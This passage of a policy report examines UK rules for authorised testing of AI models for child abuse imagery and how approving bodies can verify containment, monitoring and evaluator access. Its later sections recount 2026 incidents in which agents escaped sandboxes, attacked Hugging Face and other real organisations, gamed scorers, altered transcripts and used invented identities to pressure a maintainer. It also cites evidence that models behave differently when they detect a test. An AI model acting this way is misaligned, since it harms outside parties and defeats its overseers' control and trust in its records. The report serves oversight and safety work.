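| Paying for checks | Permitted, through fees charged under the regulations |
| Reporting a leak or a failed safeguard | Not mentioned, but conditions could require it |
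| Suspending or withdrawing an authorisation | Permitted |
| Punishing a breach of conditions | Permitted, with a fine as the maximum |

The fees could be important because official bodies often skip inspections for lack of budget. The memorandum says that the fees may cover monitoring of compliance as well as the authorisation process. But they can only recover the cost of functions that the minister carries out under the regulations, so they can fund monitoring only if the regulations make it one of those functions.

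Section 110 of the same Act, which lets ministers make rules on checking the age and consent of people who appear in online pornography, is more explicit about supervision. It provides for a regulator that can demand information by notice and possibly impose financial penalties. Section 111 has no comparable passage, although its list of what the regulations may contain is not exhaustive. A minister could require a tester to admit inspectors and hand over records as a condition of its authorisation. If the tester refused, the minister could withdraw the authorisation but might have no separate power to get the records and find out what had happened to the images.

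Lord Hanson told peers that testing would be subject to "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", which is more than the Act requires. If the regulations deliver that, many of the safeguards may be checked. But the promise leaves open who would oversee the testing, and a later minister could make much weaker regulations without breaching section 111.

The minister's best protection may be the choice of tester. Because the power extends to officials, the government could run the most sensitive tests itself, on its own equipment, without relying on the developer's word about storage or deletion. It would still need the developer to hand over the model, since section 111 provides a defence but no right of access. It would also need staff who are able and willing to do unpleasant and technically difficult work. Authorising the developer is cheaper and lets people who can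 repair the model run the tests, but it leaves the applicant in charge of all the safeguards.

### The call for compulsory testing

Developers do not have to apply for authorisation. When the government announced the power in November 2025, the children's charity NSPCC welcomed it but called for a legal duty on developers to test. The scale of the problem supports the NSPCC's case. According to the government's factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. This was an increase of 26,385%, which implies about 13 the year before.

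The government has so far chosen to permit testing but not require it. Its memorandum describes continuous testing as "critical", yet sections 111 and 112 contain no duty to test. Newer rules from the communications regulator Ofcom mainly concern what happens on online services. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* lists measures such as banning users who generate or share the material and detecting it automatically. These may catch images after someone has made them, but a developer can't use them to find out what its model can produce before releasing it.

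Voluntary testing makes it harder for ministers to insist on checks, because a company that finds the inspections or fees too burdensome can avoid the legal risk by selling its model untested. A duty to test models before sale would remove that option, but each refusal of an authorisation would then hold up a product, and ministers might accept weak safeguards to avoid the delay. They could reduce that pressure by allowing an approved outside tester to do the work for companies whose own safeguards were not good enough.

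### A tester's position in the United States

As of September 2025, Mithani found no federal protection in the United States for companies or researchers who test whether a model can create child sexual abuse images. Such AI-generated images are generally illegal there. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that receives reports of such material, was the only group with federal authorisation to handle it. An engineer at Thorn said his team had to wait for feedback from partners who could lawfully store and review the material, which slowed its work. Thorn would do more testing itself if the law were clearer.

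Few companies discuss their testing, possibly because they fear the legal consequences. Several, including Meta and Microsoft, committed in 2024 to principles drawn up by Thorn that include red-teaming for child sexual exploitation material. Anthropic told Mithani that its experts test for this material, but it had not published details. An authorising body would know very little about the safeguards around these tests, and no such body is clearly in charge of them.

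In August 2026, in *United States v. Anderegg*, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a possession charge against a man who had used an image model to make realistic child abuse images. According to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, the court held that the First Amendment protects possession at home of AI-generated images that do not depict a particular child. It relied on Supreme Court precedents from 1969 and 2002.

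This ruling would do little to protect a company, because its servers are not a private home, its model might reproduce a real child's face, and the ruling left in place the separate charges for producing and distributing the images. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, calls the decision narrow by design and notes that the judge who wrote it invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the precedents. He adds that its constitutional basis has no real counterpart in Britain. Another federal court refused to dismiss similar charges against an Ohio man, and a jury then convicted him of receiving and possessing AI-generated images, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*.

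Arkansas protects some testers under a law its governor signed in April 2025, which bans possession of realistic AI-generated abuse images. The Arkansas Legislature's *HB1877* (2025) exempts an "interactive computer service" for images generated in adversarial testing, if it tests in good faith to prevent, detect or reduce the risk of AI systems making such images. "Interactive computer service" is a term from federal internet law that mostly describes online platforms and providers, so an independent evaluator might not qualify. The exemption doesn't require an official to approve the safeguards beforehand, and it has no effect on federal charges.

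Two bills in Congress deal with related work:

- The PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act would protect companies from civil claims if they follow an official framework for finding and removing abuse images in training data, according to Congress.wiki's summary of the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. Protection from civil claims would not stop a prosecution, and screening data is a different activity from asking a finished model to make an image.
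- The Safe Cloud Storage Act would limit the liability of approved companies that store abuse material for law enforcement. It had moved from one chamber of Congress to the other by 21 May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*.

The *Safe Cloud Storage Act* is a useful comparison with section 111, although it would not protect AI testers. According to Congress.wiki's summary, the bill would require federal cybersecurity standards and annual independent audits. An Act can therefore require independent audits of people who hold illegal images without fixing every technical detail, since the standards can change while the audit duty remains. British ministers could include the same requirement in regulations under their existing power.

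Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for testing models. She told Mithani that the Justice Department could instead publish a promise not to prosecute, as it did for security researchers in 2022, or that the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could cancel either one. The Department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but she thinks there would be too many to negotiate. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI has asked for state laws that would enable a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work.

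A safe harbour could also attract offenders who pose as safety staff. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but a genuine employee could still leave illegal images on a badly secured server. If the safe harbour required no prior authorisation, no official would have occasion to inspect the server first.

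## Which safeguards an approving body can check

An authorising body can make a developer's promises conditions of approval, but it must then check whether the developer keeps them. It has four main ways to check: reading documents, inspecting the site, trying to defeat the safeguard in a live trial, and receiving the test system's logs continuously. Documents record what the developer has promised to do, and an inspection shows what was in place on the day. A live trial shows whether the safeguard stops the violations attempted in it. Logs cover the evaluation itself, if they are complete and unedited.

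The table applies these methods to six safeguards. In the invented case, the developer promised four of them. Its application left out the other two, protection of the model's weights and incident reporting, so the institute should ask about them. The entries are inferences from ordinary security practice, not measurements.

| Safeguard | Document | Site inspection | Live trial | Continuous logs | Left on trust |
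|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Planned connections and exceptions | Cables and settings on that day | The routes someone tried were closed | Traffic past the logged points | Routes nobody tried or logged |
| Staff vetting and access control | Who has approval, and on what grounds | Whether accounts match the approved names | Whether the system refuses an unlisted account | Which accounts logged in and what they opened | What approved people intend, remember or photograph |
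| Monitoring with power to halt | What should trigger a halt, and who decides | Whether someone is on duty with that power | The share of staged violations caught, and how fast | Alerts and the response to them | Violations unlike the staged ones |
| Protection of weights | The security standard the developer claims | Locks, separate networks, storage | Whether hired attackers failed in the time they had | Large or unusual transfers | Resistance to a state, or to a trusted insider |
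| Deletion of outputs | The promise, and later a certificate | Empty storage in known places | Whether marked test files disappear from those places | Copying before deletion | Copies nobody knows about |
| Incident reporting | Deadlines, contacts, what counts as an incident | Whether staff know the procedure | Whether a drill produces a report in time | Events to compare with the reports received | Events nobody noticed or logged |

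### Isolation, staff and weights

Network isolation is probably the easiest of the six to check. Before the first run, the institute's engineers can put a small program of their own in the test environment and have it try to reach outside addresses by every route they can think of. If any attempt succeeds, the environment isn't isolated as the developer promised, and the institute learns this before a model has used the gap. If they all fail, the institute has learned only about those routes, and a model that is good at hacking will have 2,000 runs in which to look for others.

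Documents are useful here because they show the planned exceptions to isolation. A hacking agent often needs to install software, so a developer may let the environment fetch it through one supervised server. That can be a sensible design, but a model that took over the server might reach other systems. An inspector walking round the server room could easily miss this connection, since isolation often consists of software settings. The inspector can confirm isolation by eye only if the machines have no cable or wireless link to anything else.

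Settings can also change after the institute inspects them. An engineer might open a connection two days later to fix a fault, for example. Logs from the edge of the network would show this if the developer's staff could not alter them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest keeping such logs on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which later edits are visible. However, a blockchain can't reveal an event that the developer never logged.

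The institute can check staff access by comparing the approved names with the active accounts. If a government agency did the background checks, the institute can confirm them with the agency. If the developer did them, the institute has to judge both how good the checks were and whether the developer is reporting them honestly.

Protection of the model's weights is harder to check, because it depends on who wants to steal them. Tlaie and Farrell use a five-level scale of attackers that runs from hobby hackers to well-resourced state campaigns. An institute can hire a team to imitate the lower levels, but it can't hire a hostile intelligence service, so safeguards that hold up in a trial give little evidence of protection against the top of the scale. Limits on outgoing traffic help at every level, because the weights of a leading model fill a very large file and a slow connection makes theft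 slower and easier to detect.

The institute should also confirm that the model under test is the one in the application. Tlaie and Farrell recommend a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector can watch the test machine compute the hash and compare it with the one in the application.

### Deletion and incident reports

An inspector cannot prove that the developer has deleted every copy of the outputs. They can search the places the developer names, but could miss a copy on a laptop or in an automatic backup. Controlling copying from the start is more practical. If the developer stores the outputs only in encrypted form, an inspector can watch someone destroy the key, which makes all the encrypted copies unreadable. The institute would still have to trust that nobody had saved the key or an unencrypted transcript.

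A drill is the best test of incident reporting. The institute arranges a harmless breach with one senior person at the developer, tells nobody else, and times the report. Staff have no reason to hide a harmless breach, whereas a real incident might embarrass the company or delay a release, so a quick report in a drill doesn't show that they would report a serious failure. To check that, the institute needs logs it can compare with the reports, or employees who can speak to it without going through their managers.

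A weakness of document reviews in all six cases is that the developer supplies the evidence. When METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, its non-public evidence consisted of existing internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Reviewers can find contradictions in such evidence, ask for missing pages and notice when two engineers describe a system differently. But they can't easily discover something that isn't in the documents and that no interviewee brings up.

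### What 300 successful halts prove

Monitoring is the safeguard that gains most from a live trial, because the result is a number. Suppose the institute stages 300 violations in the invented case, for example by planting a program that contacts a forbidden address, and the developer's monitor catches all of them. If the monitor's true miss rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 catches in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

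(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The trial is therefore compatible with a miss rate of about 1%. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.)

Now suppose that 40 of the 2,000 runs include a real violation. At a miss rate of 0.99%, the chance that the monitor misses at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0099)^40 ≈ 0.33

The 33% is the highest chance consistent with the trial, not a forecast. If the true miss rate were 0.1%, the chance would be about 4%, but the institute can't tell from 300 successes which figure is closer to the truth. To bring the 33% down to 5%, the monitor would have to catch about 2,340 staged violations without a miss, which is more than the number of runs in the planned test. A single miss in the 300 would raise the upper bound on the miss rate to about 1.6%, and the 33% to 47%.

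*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) applies the same kind of reasoning to claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It reports that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. It also describes a procedure that checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once there is enough. When the ability is absent, this procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. An institute could use it to shorten a monitoring trial.

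Their corrections for testing several claims at once also apply here. Suppose the 300 staged violations consist of five types with 60 attempts each. If the institute wants a bound for every type, and 95% confidence that all five hold, the bound rises from 1% for the whole set to about 7.4% for each type. Similar attempts also weaken the bound. If the 300 are minor variations on ten scripts, and the monitor reacts the same way to every variation of a script, the institute has the equivalent of ten trials and a bound of about 26%.

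All of this assumes that real violations resemble the staged ones, and there are several reasons to doubt it:

- People designed the staged violations, so these cover routes that people thought of. A model may find another.
- If the developer knows the scripts, its engineers may have tuned the monitor to catch them.
- A model that follows an instruction to break a rule may write the instruction into its reasoning, where a monitor can read it. A model that breaks the rule unprompted may write nothing of the kind.
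- The model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives direct evidence for the last of these. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when Apollo removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when it inserted such passages. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, although the model put this into words in only 0.8%. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning would miss most of those cases.

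The institute can supplement the trial by reading a random sample of the real transcripts. If 40 of the 2,000 transcripts contain violations, a sample of 200 has about a 98% chance of including at least one, so sampling is a good check on whether violations are common. It is a poor check on the monitor, because if the monitor missed a single violation, the sample has only a 10% chance of including it.

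### Levels of access

Most proposals for letting outsiders in are about understanding the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, and combine them into three levels:

- Access Level 1 is "black-box" access. Evaluators send prompts and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning. They can use versions without trained refusals and switch the classifiers off. They get basic information about the model and at least 20 business days.
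- Access Level 2 is "grey-box" access. Evaluators can also train the model further on their own data, see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words and see how the classifiers respond. The developer explains its own evaluation methods in detail.
- Access Level 3 is "white-box" access. Evaluators can also read and change the model's internal activity and test the classifiers separately. They receive full internal reports and transcripts, and more than 20 business days.

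The paper matches these levels, by its own interpretation, to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it concretely. Outside evaluators at the time got less time than even the first level calls for, since those testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already offer the second level safely. They found no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

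Little of this concerns containment, even though Level 1 already lets an outsider run a test with the safeguards off. The information in the scheme covers training data, how the product is set up, internal test results and "safety mitigations", which are mostly the product's own filters. The closest item to a safeguard around the test is the rules on which employees can reach the system, and these appear only at Level 3. An institute could have the highest level of access and still not know whether the test environment was connected to the internet, so it has to ask specifically for network settings, staff lists and monitoring logs.

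At the lowest level of disclosure, a developer may give evaluators only assertions about its internal tests. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. A signed statement like this makes it easier to hold someone responsible later, but the safeguard or result it describes remains unchecked.

### The European Commission's draft rules

The European Commission has proposed access that comes closer to what an approving body needs. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), a draft implementing regulation of 12 March 2026 specifies that this covers the weights, the infrastructure that hosts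 the model, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. With infrastructure access, an official could look at the network settings instead of asking for a description of them.

The draft would also let the Commission order a provider to switch off logging that could track an evaluation, which stops the provider from studying the test and adjusting the model to it. In a hazardous test, though, the monitor that detects if the model escapes might rely on the same logs, so the Commission would need its own monitor before giving the order.

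Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, supports the access powers but lists gaps. The draft sets no length for an evaluation, doesn't require the Commission to publish the results, and doesn't explicitly extend access to versions without safety protections. Its test of an outside expert's independence covers only the previous 12 months, and includes formal contracts but not research funding or free computing. The test also contains criteria that the Commission need only take "into account".

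Uuk commented in April 2026, when the regulation was still a draft. The Commission may have changed these powers after consultation, so an official who wants to rely on them should look for the adopted text. The powers are for evaluating models under the AI Act and do not create a procedure for approving a developer's own dangerous tests.

### Apollo's case for deeper access

Apollo Research argues that black-box testing is losing its value as models get better at recognising tests. It wants evaluators to have access, at a minimum, to the model's raw written reasoning, its internal activity and versions with fewer protections, and to be able to train the model further. If a developer can reduce a model's awareness of testing by adjusting its internal activity, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should be able to do the same. It also proposes that outside evaluators get the same access that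 internal ones had, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

Apollo's work consists of evaluations like these, so it has an interest in the answer. The o3 experiment still supports Apollo's main point, because it required the ability to edit the model's reasoning. The case is strongest for tests of deception. Someone measuring whether a model can exploit a known software flaw may need much less access.

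Parity would also be a useful rule for containment. The developer's security staff will normally have a live view of the test's network traffic, and an institute could ask for the same view. The institute would then only have to argue about why an official should see less than an employee, rather than write a list of technical requirements for each new system.

### The developers' security objection

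Developers have real reasons to limit access, several of which Charnock and colleagues describe. An evaluator who can retrain a model or probe its classifiers learns how to defeat its safeguards, and those methods could leak. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal parts of its design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan an actual attack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Setting up secure access also takes staff time.

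Attackers target evaluators as well. METR reported two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A developer could fairly ask what would have happened if the key had given access to an unreleased model, though the incidents don't show that METR is careless.

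Evaluators could work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, with temporary accounts, minimal permissions and a record of every action. Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The developer could put its model there and the evaluator its tests, so that neither saw the other's secrets. Tlaie and Farrell considered this the most promising technical option but said in March 2025 that nobody knew whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. Charnock and colleagues add that current versions need all parties to be online at the same time. Computing on encrypted data would hide even more, but Tlaie and Farrell thought it far from ready for large language models.

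They prefer that evaluators work at the developer's site, so that sensitive material never leaves it. Other industries do this with reading rooms, escorts and screened visitors. The difficulty is mainly political. A state may see a foreign inspector as a spy or a threat to its sovereignty, and AI has no international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. A British institute that wants to inspect servers in Virginia faces these obstacles, most of which an American agency visiting an American developer avoids.

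Security is a weaker objection to checks on containment than to white-box access to the model. To find out whether the network is isolated, the institute in the invented case needs settings, logs and permission to run a small test program, but not the weights. Details of a security system can also help an attacker, so the developer can reasonably insist that officials read them on site, but it has less reason to refuse access altogether.

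### Access that a government can lose

AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, but in autumn 2026 it became unclear how secure those agreements were. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico reported in September, citing two unnamed people, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. AISI wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

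On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had worked for weeks with the US government and the developers to keep its access. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely. The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not name all the models. The one Narayan named was Google's, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the announcement does not show that AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

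Narayan said that a country that depends on technology from elsewhere has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. If AISI had authorised a two-week test because it had live access to the logs, a request from another government could have ended that access halfway through. Before it agrees to a test, an authorising body in this position needs to know whether the test would stop if the body lost access.

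### What became of the embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his statement that they would verify safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Such access could give an authorising body much of the information it lacks, if the evaluators could pass on what they saw.

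Of the two companies, Anthropic has gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content.

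Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report. Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture for evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

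OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and their terms are narrower:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for attempts by models to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, though not merely because it is unfavourable, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports.
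- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides on requests for more, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, looking for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed.
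- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Contact with staff is the most disputed term. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, called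 Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

These limits matter especially for incident reporting. When a test goes outside its scope, an engineer may be the only source of that information, and is unlikely to speak freely if the company knows about the conversation in advance.

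Gyges objects to the arrangement, arguing that METR is too small, has close social ties to Anthropic's staff and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. The last point is hard to answer while access is voluntary. The findings still have some value, because an evaluator who can publish its limits can also announce that a developer has denied it access. METR had less freedom in an earlier exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), where the participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

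The embedded teams could still help an authorising body, but mostly by checking monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI and METR have already run a stress test of OpenAI's monitors and have a preliminary agreement for another assessment. The stress test resembles the live trial of monitoring in the table. The published descriptions of the other three OpenAI assessments cover how models behave and whether tests reveal that behaviour. They do not mention checking that a hacking test is isolated or that its outputs are deleted.

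California law so far gives outside auditors little help. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire any. It also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", generally within 15 days, but the definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It would probably not cover an agent that escaped a test and broke into a stranger's server without hurting anyone. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An institute that wants to hear about an escape during a two-week test would have to require faster reporting than either law does, as a condition of its approval.

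## How safeguards failed in the 2026 cyber evaluations

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that AI agents had attacked real systems or real people during tests of hacking ability. In all three cases, the organisation that wanted the results had decided that the test was safe to run. None of the three describes getting approval from an outside body first. The incidents show which faults such a body would have needed to find, but not whether it would have found them.

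### OpenAI's test and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. It ran the tests on its own systems with the classifiers off. To contain the agents, it relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" this sandbox.

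As a planned exception, the sandbox let agents fetch software from an internal server that could reach the internet. From 8 July, agents used previously unknown flaws in that server to get out of the sandbox. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public with its protections on.

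The agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score them, so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that they could not complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An authorising body could have asked OpenAI to leave out any task not known to be solvable. OpenAI would have learned a little less about the limits of its models, but the body could have checked that OpenAI had complied without access to any servers.

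OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that exposed the agents on 19 July, 11 days after they first reached the internet. By then the attack was over, because most of the agents had stopped on 12 July, apparently when some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face had locked out the rest the next day. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

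### The warnings before the restart

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the same software server on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation, but the people on call advised there was no need to stop it. The agents kept going until the server failed on 4 July.

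OpenAI then found the takeover, repaired the flaw, rebuilt the server and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents got out again a day later. A team at the company had noticed agents leaving each other messages during training in late May, but when OpenAI approved the restart, the leaders handling the July failure did not know how significant this was.

An outside inspector who tried to get out of the sandbox before the test would probably have failed, because the flaws were unknown and OpenAI's own checks had missed them. Reading the network plan would have been more useful, because it would have shown that thousands of agents shared a server connected to the internet. The inspector could then have asked OpenAI to load the software in advance instead of using that connection.

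The best opportunity for an outside check was the restart on 7 July. Anyone who asked for the incident record would have learned that agents in the same evaluation had just taken over the same server. They might still have accepted the repairs, as OpenAI's staff did, but they could also have asked who was watching the agents. They would then have learned that OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations.

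OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This probably slightly overstates what the monitors that existed in July could do, because the company has since improved its monitoring with hindsight from the investigation. Even so, the claim suggests that OpenAI already knew how to build the missing safeguard.

### What the outside investigation could establish

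In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had also made the record show a different command from the one it ran. The tampering was small in scale, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people. But an authorising body that plans to rely on transcripts still has to protect its logs from the model under test as well as from the developer's staff.

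The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and METR took no payment. However, OpenAI set their questions and the dates they could examine, and could redact non-public information. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside their scope.

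There is therefore good independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but much less about how OpenAI made its decisions. The account of the missed warnings comes mostly from the company itself. It is unflattering enough to be credible, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that it is complete.

### Anthropic's tests with a contractor

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

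The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic began its search on 23 July, so the first break-ins went undetected for about 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by 24 July.

The tests used environments from Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluation partners. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines in the environment were online, and neither company knew.

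An authorising body would have been in an even weaker position than Anthropic, because it would have relied on Anthropic's word that the tests were isolated, and Anthropic had not checked this itself. In the invented case, the institute should therefore find out whether the developer has verified its four promises itself or is passing on a contractor's assurances.

The false instruction made the damage worse, because the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In four runs, an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into the third organisation, then concluded that its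 target was real and stopped.

Anthropic sees a tentative sign here that newer models behave better, but the evidence is very weak because each model faced a different scenario. Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, correctly reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that the internet it was using was fake. An authorising body therefore shouldn't count on a model to recognise that containment has failed.

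An outside check would almost certainly have found this fault. An inspector would only have had to run a program that tried to open an ordinary website from every machine a model might use, including the intended targets. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections carefully beforehand or watching the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem. The inspector could also have searched online for the fictional company's name and found the real company that shared it.

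Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models' values. It has an interest in that view, but the open connection and the false instruction support it. The view fits less well with the four runs in which Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the company was real. Both explanations have the same implication for a decision on approval. Safety depended on the isolation, because the models ran without the classifiers that Anthropic says would have blocked this behaviour in its public products.

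If several developers use the same contractor's environment, one bad setting can expose all of their tests. An authorising body that learns of a fault at a contractor should ask which other tests used the same set-up, including tests it has already approved.

### AISI's tests with the internet on

AISI both approved and ran its own tests. Unlike Anthropic, it knew its agents were online, because it had connected them on purpose so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers.

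The sandbox that protected AISI's other systems held, and no agent tried to break out of it. But AISI had wrongly assumed that the models would show restraint towards people outside. It had not told them to leave strangers alone because models trained to behave well had not clearly needed that instruction. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

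In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. The volunteer refused the code. Someone else was suspicious of the agent's code and opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but this was largely due to the caution of strangers who had never agreed to take part in a test.

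The out-of-scope actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. The agents had been active for about three days. AISI found them through its general security monitoring, because it had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation.

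A mistake in the instructions also contributed. In some runs, it led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. These runs resembled the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test, but AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible factors, including the lack of explicit prohibitions.

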